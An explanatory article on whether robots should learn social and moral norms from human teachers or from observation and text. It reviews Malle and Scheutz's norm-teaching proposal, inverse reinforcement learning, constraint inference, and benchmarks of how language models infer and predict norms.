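# Will people teach robots social and moral norms, and can robots learn them without teachers?

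## What it means to teach a robot a norm

A robot that assists nurses in a hospital may have to take medication to a patient's room. The task specifies what to carry and where, but not whether the robot should announce itself before going in or wait outside while a doctor is at the bedside. Nurses on the ward know what colleagues and patients expect of them in such cases, and the robot needs to acquire that knowledge too, although few nurses could write all of it down.

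Social and moral norms are the rules of behaviour that members of a community follow and hold one another to. Robots could learn them through norm teaching, a proposed approach in which people deliberately teach a robot a norm by telling it what to do, showing it, or correcting it. The psychologist Bertram Malle at Brown University and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University have developed this proposal with colleagues since 2014. The main alternative is for robots to learn norms from human behaviour or writing without anyone setting out to teach them.

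### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context. Two conditions apply. Enough members of the community must in fact follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand of each other that they follow it. In symbols a norm is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

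N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

One example is the norm that anyone who brings medication into a patient's room should announce themselves. S is the community, here the staff and patients of one hospital, since other hospitals may have different norms. C is the context, which includes the place, the time, the event, and the people present and their roles. In this example, the context is a medication delivery in a patient's room. A is the action, announcing oneself.

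D_f is the deontic force of the norm ("deontic" means relating to duty and permission). It measures how strongly the community demands the action, on a scale from -1 for what it forbids, through 0 for what it leaves optional, to +1 for what it requires. Norms with positive values are prescriptions, and those with negative values are prohibitions. Everyday English has words for these grades, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" down to "forbidden". Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people distinguished such grades consistently and largely agreed on them. P is prevalence, the share of the community that follows the norm. If the ward insists fairly firmly on the announcement and nine people in ten make it, the entry might be D_f = +0.7 and P = 0.9 (the figures are invented).

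Force and prevalence need separate entries because one can be high while the other is low. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that when a community's norms are changing, people sometimes go on demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody demands very strongly, because they benefit from following it. A robot that only counted how often nurses announce themselves could estimate prevalence (P) but would still have to guess at force (D_f).

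The force value matters when norms conflict. A ward may have the norm "be quiet in a patient's room" as well as the norm about announcing oneself. A finer description of the context removes this conflict, since the second norm applies only when delivering medication. Other conflicts remain however finely one describes the context, such as when only a lie would save someone's life. The robot then has to break the weaker norm to keep the stronger one. Malle, Rosen and colleagues even treat efficiency as a norm, with a mild force of perhaps +0.3, so that the robot can weigh speed against politeness on a single scale.

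A prescription also gives a robot more information than a prohibition does. One prescription is enough to identify an action, whereas a prohibition only rules one out, and there is no obvious limit to the number of things a robot must not do in a patient's room.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz deliberately leave sanctions, the expressions of approval or disapproval that follow what someone did, out of the tuple, because a community might uphold a norm so well that it never has to sanction anyone, and the norm would still be a norm. Sanctions are then evidence of a norm, and a robot in a very well-behaved community will see little of that evidence.

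This is a working definition, and other researchers divide the field differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how best to classify kinds of norm as a subject of much debate. Researchers also dispute the psychological mechanisms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists existing theories that appeal to anything from reinforcement learning to specialised adaptations for acquiring norms, and proposes a pluralist account instead. However those disputes end, the tuple is useful for robots because a robot can get each part wrong and a person could correct it.

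### Preferences, habits and values

Many things people commonly do are not norms. Malle and his co-authors use coffee as their standard example. Many coffee drinkers add milk but do not insist that others do the same, so adding milk is a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people do it and expect it of everyone else. In the tuple, adding milk has a high prevalence and a deontic force of zero.

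Habits fail the same test. Nurses with full hands may all push a door open with the shoulder, but nobody would object to a colleague who used an elbow. Malle and colleagues give an even clearer example, walking upright, which everyone does because human anatomy makes it convenient. A robot that copied what most people do would copy the shoulder push and the milk as well as the queuing.

A value such as honesty or fairness is an ideal that a person can serve through many actions in many settings, whereas a norm specifies an action for a context. For example, a hospital ward expresses the value of respect for patients partly through the norm "announce yourself when you bring medication." A robot given only the value could not determine whether to speak up or let the patient sleep, since either might be respectful.

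### Ways for a robot to acquire a norm

The oldest method is programming. An engineer writes the rule "if delivering medication, then announce yourself", and the robot follows it. Malle and colleagues class this as a form of instruction. They note that even when the rule is right, the robot must still recognise when it applies and choose a specific form of the action.

In supervised learning, people supply examples labeled with the correct answers, such as a few thousand pictures of hospital scenes, each labeled with the appropriate action, and a program learns to produce the right label for new scenes. Self-supervised pretraining uses no such labels. A model learns to predict missing or upcoming parts of its data, typically the next word in a very large collection of text, and in doing so it may also learn what those texts imply about hospital manners. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained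 model with human examples, human ratings of its answers, or written principles. The people who provide these rarely belong to the community where a given robot will be used.

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. A nurse's approval or disapproval could serve as the reward. But this method requires trial and error, and Malle and colleagues do not want a robot to learn what it should not do by doing it among real people. They consider training in virtual worlds, but warn that building such worlds may be as hard as building the norms into the robot. A robot can also learn by observing others. Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technique for this, infers the goals or rewards that would explain people's behaviour. Its weakness is that when people behave well, the robot sees little evidence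 of what they are refraining from.

The most important distinction for the proposal is whether anyone is trying to teach the robot, and these technical categories do not capture it. A nurse who tells the robot "announce yourself before you go in" gives instruction, because she names the right action for the situation. If she waits until the robot has gone in, or has proposed to, and then says "that was rude", she gives evaluative feedback. In both cases she is teaching the robot a norm. If she had said the same words to a trainee while the robot stood by, the robot might still have learned something, but she would not have been teaching the robot.

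Here, unsupervised norm learning means learning norms from behaviour or text that nobody produced to teach the robot. This is broader than the usual technical meaning of "unsupervised", which is finding structure in unlabelled data. It includes inverse reinforcement learning from watching staff work on a hospital ward, and pretraining on a manual written for nurses.

### How the proposal arose

The research programme began with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research to Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, under Scheutz's direction. In an interview with Stacey (2014) for Brown University, Malle said the programme aimed to give robots "moral competence". He described a morally competent agent as one that knows its community's norms, guides its own behaviour by them, notices and evaluates violations by others, and has the vocabulary to justify itself or apologise. Malle and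 Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, set out a similar framework, with a system of norms as part of its first component, and asked how engineers could equip a machine with each component. Learning became more prominent the next year, when Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, listed flexible learning and continuous updating among the properties of the human norm system that a robot would need to reproduce.

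In April 2015, Malle made the case for teaching robots norms to a general audience in *How to Raise a Moral Robot*, an opinion piece for the website Live Science (Malle, 2015). He discussed the film *Chappie*, in which a robot with a childlike mind learns from whoever is around it, including criminals, and concluded that a learning robot needs limits on how it learns. One option he described is a rule against learning anything socially undesirable. He preferred what he called democratic robot learning, in which programmers fix a small number of fundamental norms, such as preventing harm and being polite, and the robot learns the rest from the community in which it is "raised". If one person teaches it to share and another to steal, the robot should ask the community at large which of them is the legitimate teacher.

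That answer lets the community judge its own teachers. It works against the lone thief, but much less well against a prejudice that most of the community shares. Malle himself named hostility between groups as perhaps the greatest threat that robots could learn from people, but he offered no mechanism against it beyond the hope that society would somehow protect robots from inheriting it.

A month later, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle described two ways children acquire norms. They observe regularities in what people do and how others react to departures from them, and other people teach them by showing, telling and demanding. He wanted robots to learn in both ways. For the first, he suggested feeding robots the world's film and television, with people helping to categorise what the robots saw. Observation was still part of the proposal in 2019, when Malle,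 Bello and Scheutz recommended a "hybrid" in which a robot starts with norms that researchers have identified for its role and then updates them through instruction, observation, social approval and disapproval, and requests for advice. They found continuous teaching attractive partly because a robot in a social setting will be "surrounded by teachers".

The 2020 methodology set out a procedure for this. Researchers first gather a starting norm base from the community, using surveys, training materials, manuals and interviews. The robot then proposes actions in a text-based or virtual setting, and community members correct it before it works on a real ward. Malle and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet fully tested the method. According to XPRIZE's *Brown HCRI*, a profile of the team for a technology competition, the Brown group's stated goal was to teach robots the norms of the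 community in which they are deployed. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), an experiment in which participants taught a simulated robot in a healthcare setting, treated the premise almost as a given, stating that robots "can rely on human teaching" to acquire the many nuanced norms they need.

### The argument for human teachers

The reasoning is spread over these publications. Put together, and in a somewhat stronger form than any one of them gives it, it runs:

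1. Robots that work among people need to follow the norms of the community they work in.
2. Nobody can program all of those norms in advance.
3. Behaviour and text that people produce for other purposes do not supply the missing norms on their own.
4. Ordinary people are able to teach norms to robots.
5. Ordinary people are willing to do so.

Therefore human teachers should be the main source of data about norms.

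The five premises don't strictly establish that teachers are the main source of a robot's norms. If text and observation gave a robot nine tenths of what it needs and teachers gave it the last tenth, all five premises could be true, and teachers would be indispensable but not the main source in any ordinary sense. The conclusion therefore depends on how much text and observation leave out, as well as on whether they leave anything out.

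The argument for the first premise is mostly one of principle. Scheutz and Malle observe that existing safeguards amount to measures such as avoiding collisions and following human orders, which give no guidance in morally charged situations. Malle's recurring example is a medical robot whose patient, in pain from cancer, begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor cannot be reached. Following orders does not help, because the patient is asking for something the doctor has not authorised. Norms also make behaviour predictable. People can work alongside someone who follows the same rules as they do, and a robot that knows those rules can better anticipate what people will do next.

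Hospitals could keep robots out of such decisions altogether and have them call a nurse, which may well be the better policy for the morphine. But a robot would be useless if it also called a nurse about the door and each of the many small choices that arise whenever it shares a room with people. Malle claimed that if people build robots that interact with humans and have a growing capacity to decide, then "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". That premise applies strongly to an assistant that talks to patients, but only weakly to a cart that carries linen along a corridor and stops when something blocks its way.

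The usual argument for the second premise is that there are so many norms. Malle openly speculated in Robohub that people may know more norms than words in their native language. His suggested exercise of picking ten dictionary words and counting the norms each brings to mind gives this some plausibility. The stronger reason is that norms depend heavily on context. Most of what people prescribe for one everyday scene does not apply to the next, and even "entering a patient's room" divides into entering when the patient is alone, when a doctor is present and when there are visitors. Norms also change, so a complete rulebook would be out of date soon after engineers finished it. DARPA (2017), the US military's research agency and one of the funders of the Brown work, described human norms as liable to conflict with one another and as continuously being updated.

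Narrow roles partly weaken this argument. Malle himself noted that an elder-care robot needs to know how to behave in a senior home but not in a kindergarten. The narrower the role, the more of its norms a team could write down beforehand, which is what the starting norm base relies on. The argument still supports the modest claim that programming leaves out some of the norms a robot needs, and more of them when its role is wider.

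Large language models have made it less obvious than it seemed in 2014 that someone would have to teach robots whatever engineers could not write down. Pretraining gives a machine a great deal of information about norms that no engineer entered by hand and no teacher explained. The argument now depends mainly on its third premise, where recent work is most active. *Reading the Room* (2026) contends that norms vary too much between communities, and change too quickly, for pretrained knowledge to stay accurate. *NormGym* (2026) builds a test around the same concern, in which an artificial newcomer enters an established community and must work out a hidden norm from social evidence, including the public sanction that follows each violation. The test's 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that the newcomer cannot recall them and has to learn on the spot. The test therefore cannot show how many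 of a real hospital's norms are equally out of reach of prior knowledge. A newcomer that succeeded would also have learned from the community's sanctions, without anyone necessarily having set out to teach it.

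## What a robot can and cannot learn by watching people

The third premise of the argument for human teachers is that behaviour and text produced for purposes other than teaching do not supply the missing norms on their own. Malle and colleagues give the main defence of this premise for behaviour in their 2019 paper on norm competence. They divide the evidence for a norm into explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and expressions of approval or disapproval. They argue that a robot that only watched people would miss too much of this evidence.

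### Four kinds of evidence

Explicit instruction is the most direct way for a robot to learn a norm. A sign that reads "Visitors are required to sign in" states the action and part of the context, and the word "required" shows that the norm is more binding than if the sign had used "suggested". Instructions can also indicate how many people follow a norm, as when a host remarks that everybody here is making a donation. But they always leave out detail. Someone reading the sign still has to work out whether a robot delivering linen counts as a visitor. Instructions are also scarce. Few laws are displayed publicly, and Malle and colleagues suspect that spoken instructions are even rarer.

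A robot can also read or overhear instructions meant for others, but the dispute about observation is mostly about the evidence it has to gather by watching what people do and how others react.

What people do is good evidence of how widely a norm is followed, at least for norms that tell people to do something, but only indirect evidence of how strongly the norm obliges them (its deontic force). A newcomer to a cafeteria sees whether other diners clear their own dishes and does the same, and children make such inferences from the age of two or three.

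The consequences of an action can help a robot tell whether people are following a norm or just doing what they want. If people do something that puts them at a disadvantage, such as waiting at an ice-cream stand when each would rather order at once, a norm is a likely explanation. The same is true when an action mainly benefits others, like holding a door. A rare action that visibly hurts someone, such as taking a stranger's ice cream, probably breaks a prohibition. But to recognize a disadvantage, the robot has to compare what the person did with what else they could have done, and know which they would have preferred. It can't observe the alternatives or the preference directly.

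Disapproval is the clearest sign of a prohibition. When people scold someone for pushing into a queue, the offender and every bystander learn the rule, and how strongly people react, from a glance to a shout, indicates how serious the rule is. Approval is a weaker guide to what people must do, because they tend to reserve it for those who do more than a norm requires.

### Where watching falls short

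The most serious gap in what a robot can learn by watching people is prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could record. A small calculation shows how little evidence the absence of a behaviour can provide.

Suppose a robot accompanies staff on 200 visits to a corridor with a medicine room, and nobody ever goes in. The robot has to judge whether entry is forbidden. Say that the chance of a visit without an entry is 0.999 if there is a prohibition, because someone occasionally breaks it, and 0.99 if there is none, because people rarely need anything from the room (all the figures are invented). Each visit then favours the prohibition by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and the 200 visits together favour it by

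(0.999 / 0.99)^200 ≈ 6.1

or about 6 to 1. Now suppose a nurse says "nobody is allowed in there". She might be joking or out of date, but if she is 50 times likelier to say this under a prohibition than without one, her one sentence favours the prohibition by 50 to 1. The robot would need more than 430 uneventful visits to match it. If the robot began with the assumption that one room in ten is off limits, it would put the probability of a prohibition at about 40% after the 200 visits, and at about 85% after the sentence alone.

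The calculation overstates how much a robot can learn by watching, because it treats the visits as independent. If the same ten nurses made all 200 visits and happen to keep their supplies elsewhere, the later visits add almost no evidence.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.99. If the medicine room offered a short cut to the canteen, and staff would take it on one visit in five unless a rule stopped them, 18 visits without an entry would be enough to pass 50 to 1. The absence of a behaviour is therefore good evidence of a prohibition only when people would otherwise be tempted to do it. This is a problem for robots because their needs differ from those of the people around them. Nurses do not need sockets to recharge themselves, so a robot that does could watch them for years without learning that it must not unplug a ventilator to free one.

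Instruction does not entirely remove the difficulty, because people also find prohibitions harder to recall than prescriptions. In a 2020 study by Malle and colleagues, 80 participants listed norms for everyday scenes such as a library or a beach. Those asked for prohibitions listed on average 1.5 fewer per scene than those asked for prescriptions, and agreed with one another less.

A robot that watches people may also mistake a common desire for a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing is a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest that uniformity is a clue, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. This clue is unreliable, because people also walk upright in much the same way, though no norm requires it.

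Norms that apply only to certain roles can mislead an observer too. In a classroom, pupils sit and wait for permission to speak, while the teacher stands and talks freely. A robot that pooled everyone's behaviour would mistake the teacher's for repeated rule-breaking. Including each person's role in the context fixes this, but leaves the robot fewer people to learn each norm from. The robot may have no human example for its own role, as with a medication robot on a hospital ward.

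Sanctions such as praise and disapproval would settle many of these doubts if they were common. But people are rarely praised for standing in line, and even more rarely for not doing something wrong ("good job for not cheating on the test"). Disapproval is also rare in well-behaved communities, where we would most like a robot to learn.

A robot could provoke more disapproval by breaking norms itself, but Malle and colleagues reject such experiments among people. A simulation gives an idea of what they would involve. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) trained a simulated shopper by trial and error in a supermarket with norms against shoplifting, bumping into others and stealing their carts. Early in training, the shopper could commit more than 50 violations in a single shopping trip.

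Children learn many norms without formal lessons, so they may seem to be a counterexample to this. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews an influential account on which humans inherit a mechanism that detects cues to local norms and infers the norms from them. Its supporters cite evidence that normative behaviour appears early and without teaching, such as three-year-olds protesting when a puppet fails to do the same thing as an adult. Heyes argues instead that children start with general learning processes that many species share, and build their explicit understanding of norms through social interaction. On her account, parents and educators have more responsibility for this learning than the inherited-mechanism account implies.

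Whichever account is right, a child has an advantage over a robot. Children know from their own experience that waiting is tedious and ice cream is pleasant, so they can recognise when someone is giving something up. A robot needs another source of knowledge about what people want.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced to machine learning in 2000, is the standard method for inferring what people want from what they do. It represents their wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common assumption is that people usually choose the best action but occasionally make mistakes. The algorithm then looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour likely.

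If a robot sees that nurses always knock, it might infer that knocking carries a reward. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the simplest case in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour.

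Less trivial cases affect the deontic force of a norm directly. Suppose that knocking costs a nurse 0.5 units of effort and that she suffers a penalty of size k if she fails to knock. If she always chooses the better option, she knocks whenever

k > 0.5

and her behaviour is the same whether k is 0.6 or 60. An observer cannot tell a mild expectation from an absolute requirement. If she sometimes forgets, the frequency of her lapses contains some information about k, but only for an observer who already knows how forgetful she is. The same behaviour would also fit a nurse who simply likes to knock.

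*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the same kind of data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. One comes from how rewards are represented and is unavoidable. The other arises when the observed behaviour happens to be optimal under two different rewards, and watching the same agent in a few well-chosen environments can remove it. On a ward, watching whether people still knock in an emergency, when knocking would delay help, might show a robot how much knocking matters, but the robot cannot create an emergency to find out.

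A robot can also misread people's behaviour if its model of how they make choices is wrong. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume that people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that both assumptions are often false. Some researchers have tried to learn the behavioural model and the rewards together from the same data, but Skalse and Abate report impossibility results for that approach. They also cite work in which a mistaken assumption about the available options led in some cases to catastrophically wrong inferences. A robot could make this kind of mistake if it did not know a door was locked and concluded that people dislike the room behind it.

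Ambiguity does no harm as long as a robot only has to imitate. If nurses always knock and the robot does too, the value of k matters only when knocking conflicts with another norm.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the objection to trial and error because the robot can learn the reward function without acting. But it does not separate desires from norms. Malle and colleagues point out that a single reward function mixes what benefits the individual with what benefits the community, and that without additions to the method, a robot would also misread the teacher in the classroom.

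### Inferring prohibitions from what people give up

In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no current algorithm could use the information in the consequences of behaviour, including the advantages that people forgo. Research on constraint inference had already begun to do part of this. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward, whereas constraint inference takes the reward as known and infers which actions are off limits. For example, if someone could have taken a quicker route and did not, something probably prevented them.

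Scobee and Sastry turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the probability of a person taking a route ξ grows with its reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Z is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constraint deletes some of the routes, so Z shrinks and every remaining route becomes more probable. If the deleted routes had a combined probability of p, each observed route becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable, and n observed routes favour the constraint by

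(1 / (1 − p))^n

The algorithm selects the constraint that rules out the routes with the highest total probability, without ruling out any route that someone took. This is the same calculation as in the medicine-room example, except that it assumes nobody ever breaks the rule. A ban on the short cut to the canteen is easy to learn because p is large, and a ban on entering a room that nobody needs is harder because p is small.

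Constraint inference thus answers the objection about unseen prohibitions when following the rule requires people to give something up. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. For the recordings, they first learned a reward function from people crossing the empty space, then inferred from new paths that something was in the way.

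Scobee and Sastry's method, however, does not distinguish norms from obstacles. They define a constraint as anything infeasible or prohibited, and their own example includes both the speed limit on a road and the limits of a car's engine. The distinction may not matter to a delivery robot while a door is locked, but once someone unlocks it, the robot needs to know whether it is allowed in. The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if one demonstration showed a nurse breaking the rule against entering the medicine room, the algorithm would not learn that rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes later variants for random environments, few demonstrations and several agents, but they still infer constraints from experts who obey them.

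*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies similar reasoning to rules that a whole community shares. In its simulation, agents gather apples near a river, and pollution in the river slows the growth of new apples. The learner starts with 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations, such as a duty for agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. The learner assumes that agents pursue their own rewards while obeying shared rules. After each action, it compares how probable that action would be with and without a given rule, and updates its confidence in the rule. When it sees an agent leave a neighbour's apples alone, for example, it becomes more confident in the ban.

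Three experienced agents followed five of the rules, and the learner acquired most of them within 300 steps, without sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that methods without such a model of other agents had needed millions of steps. This answers several of the objections well. The learner detected prohibitions because the apples were tempting, and it could separate norms from desires because self-interest did not explain the behaviour. Rules for cleaners mentioned the role explicitly, so the learner did not treat a cleaner's conduct as evidence about the rules for everyone else.

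Prohibitions were easier to pass on than obligations, although Malle and colleagues' analysis would suggest the opposite. In another experiment, where new agents replaced old ones that died, the ban on taking too many apples persisted when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn the ban by watching all the other agents, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that their agents kept changing which rules they were trying out, which often interrupted the longer tasks that obligations required.

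The learner's main weakness was inferring too many norms. By the end of the run it had found 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were genuine. That share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, as more watching produced more false norms. Some were harmless, because a rule about a river that is 40% dirty follows from the rule about one that is 30% dirty. Others were coincidences. The learner came to treat movement as forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning meant that nobody ever moved in those conditions. It was also too unsure of a genuine norm. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples but had to chase them to do so, and after 300 steps the learner's average confidence in that duty was still only 0.4.

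The simulation was also easier to learn in than a ward would be, because the learner could see every action, had a workable model of what the others were trying to achieve, and had a list of 68 candidates that included the five correct ones.

### Learning explicit rules from demonstrations

Malle and colleagues also objected that a robot trained through rewards learns only which action scores best, so it cannot state the norm it is following or recognise that two norms conflict. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) addressed this by inferring rules from behaviour and expressing them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at some time in the future". According to Scheutz and Little, these methods look for a small set of weighted rules that reproduces the observed behaviour as closely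 as possible. When rules conflict, the robot violates those with the lowest total weight. The rules therefore have something close to the force of obligations, and the robot can cite them in an explanation. But the methods were feasible only in small domains, and they did not represent obligations and prohibitions as such.

Scheutz and Little's own method is much simpler. Their learner watches demonstrators who break no norms. If it sees only one action in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory, and if it sees several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden.

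In the simulated supermarket, the learner watched 1,000 demonstrations of how to fetch a shopping basket, given by another program that Scheutz and Little had trained with penalties for violations. The learner had a choice of actions at 349 floor positions, and it found an obligatory action for 278 of them, or 80%. This left so few decisions that it could complete the task almost from the start, and it committed no violations while learning. By comparison, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours to train on the same task. A second algorithm used two demonstrations of a full shopping trip to derive more general rules: get a basket, pick up items, pay, and leave.

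The method gives the robot explicit rules without trial and error that breaks norms. It assumes that anything the robot has not seen people do is forbidden. After a single visit on which nobody entered the medicine room, the robot would treat that room as forbidden, along with every other place where nobody happened to go. This caution is safe in a supermarket, but on a ward it could keep the robot from reaching a patient who has fallen in a part of the room that no one had crossed before. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this problem for any robot that an accident pushes into an unfamiliar state, since it would not know how to get out.

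The method does not distinguish norms from habits. Scheutz and Little concede that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one, and a "forbidden" action merely inefficient. A rule that shoppers must turn north at a particular floor tile is not a norm in any community. The general rules are more plausible, but the method does not distinguish paying, which is a serious obligation, from picking up a basket, which is not, because all the demonstrators did both. The method also assumes that everyone observed follows the same norms, so a robot using it in a classroom could conclude that pupils and teacher alike may stand up and talk, unless its description of the situation included their roles.

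### Learning from other people's sanctions

Sanctions can supply the missing information about demand. In the medicine-room example, one entry on its own would count 10 to 1 against a prohibition, since the chance of an entry is 0.001 with a prohibition and 0.01 without one. That would more than cancel the evidence from the 200 visits. But a colleague might rebuke the person who went in. If half of all entries draw a rebuke when there is a prohibition, and one in 200 when there is none, the entry and the rebuke together count 10 to 1 in favour of the prohibition.

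A robot that learns prohibitions by watching people enforce them has to wait for someone to break the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement as one of its research questions. *NormGym* shows that current language models make limited use of enforcement even when it is plentiful.

In that test, a model plays the newcomer among five to nine scripted characters in a simulated café, shop or similar place, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the hidden norm. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's stated belief about the norm and give it new tasks. It passes only if it completes them without a violation. The strongest model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 55.3% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so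 most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The best human performances averaged 88%, so people can solve the tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

With sanctions to go by, GPT-5.6 Sol could tell a common behaviour from a required one. The researchers took eight norms that the model had mastered and gave all the scripted characters an additional habit that nobody sanctioned. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight.

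Other results strengthen the case against relying on observation. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must keep a certain distance from members of another social group. It saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but revised its belief only after one of its own moves was sanctioned. The models thus learned mainly from the kind of trial and error that Malle and colleagues want to keep away from real people. Additional training raised a small model's score on unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model could still learn almost nothing from what others did.

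The evidence was adequate, since human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, either alone or combined with their own mistakes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also shows that a program can learn a norm from compliance alone if it has a model of what people would otherwise have done. The language models had no such model built in, and their general knowledge did not make up for the lack of one.

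Learning a norm in *NormGym* is easier than learning one on a hospital ward in some respects. At least one character always breaks the norm, every violation draws an immediate and public sanction, and the norm never changes. In a well-run hospital, a robot might wait months to see a violation and then miss the raised eyebrow that followed. But the test's norms are arbitrary, so a model can't use prior knowledge to work them out, whereas a robot on a real ward might already have learned from text that medicine rooms are usually off limits.

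## What models trained on large amounts of text know about norms

Text supplies much of the evidence that a robot misses when it only watches people. People who silently obey a prohibition also put "staff only" signs on doors, warn new colleagues in handbooks, and complain online about visitors who walk in anyway. In the medicine-room example, one sentence provided more evidence than 400 uneventful visits did, and a large collection of text contains such sentences about many kinds of room. If text supplies the norms that observation misses, the third premise of the argument for human teachers fails, and much of the need for teachers disappears.

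### What text contains that behaviour does not

Text contains reports of blame as well as prohibitions, because people like to retell sanctions that a robot would rarely see. A novel or a forum thread may describe who broke a rule, who objected and how angrily, which is evidence of how binding the rule is. Text can also include the reasons for a norm, as when a handbook explains that staff knock so that patients have time to cover themselves. A robot could infer from this that knocking matters less when the room is empty, which it could not learn by counting knocks.

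Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) compiled *NormBank*, a collection of 155,000 norms for particular situations, each tied to details such as the setting, people's roles and ages, and the country. A slight change to one detail can cancel a norm. Ziems and colleagues also found evidence that neural models can help extend the collection reliably, which suggests that these models pick up at least some of the ways norms depend on context.

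Text has gaps too, because people mostly write about what they find worth mentioning. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rarely state rules as obvious as not using a stranger's toothbrush, while a general norm like showing respect is too abstract to help much.

The case for learning norms from text is stronger if people also follow norms by completing learned patterns, as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes. On this view, a nurse knocks at a patient's door because the situation resembles others she has known and knocking continues the pattern. She need not look up a rule and weigh it. Developers also train language models to continue patterns, so if the theory is right, saying that a model "only" predicts the next word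 is a weak objection. However, the theory does not show that text contains the right patterns. The nurse learned hers over years on the ward, partly from colleagues' corrections, and nobody wrote most of that experience down.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

The best evidence that language models have learned norms comes from comparing them with individual people. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had ratings from 555 people in the United States, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario,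 and averaged its answers.

The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were, on average, from the group averages, and did the same for GPT-4.5. The model was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of them. Three later models came close.

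| Model | Average error (points) | People outperformed | People outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These results directly challenge the teaching proposal. A nurse who teaches a robot passes on her own view of what is appropriate, which is an imperfect guide to the community's view. If a language model estimates the community's view better than almost any individual does, a robot has less reason to ask an individual. It could outperform the model by averaging the answers of enough teachers, but that would take more than a few willing nurses.

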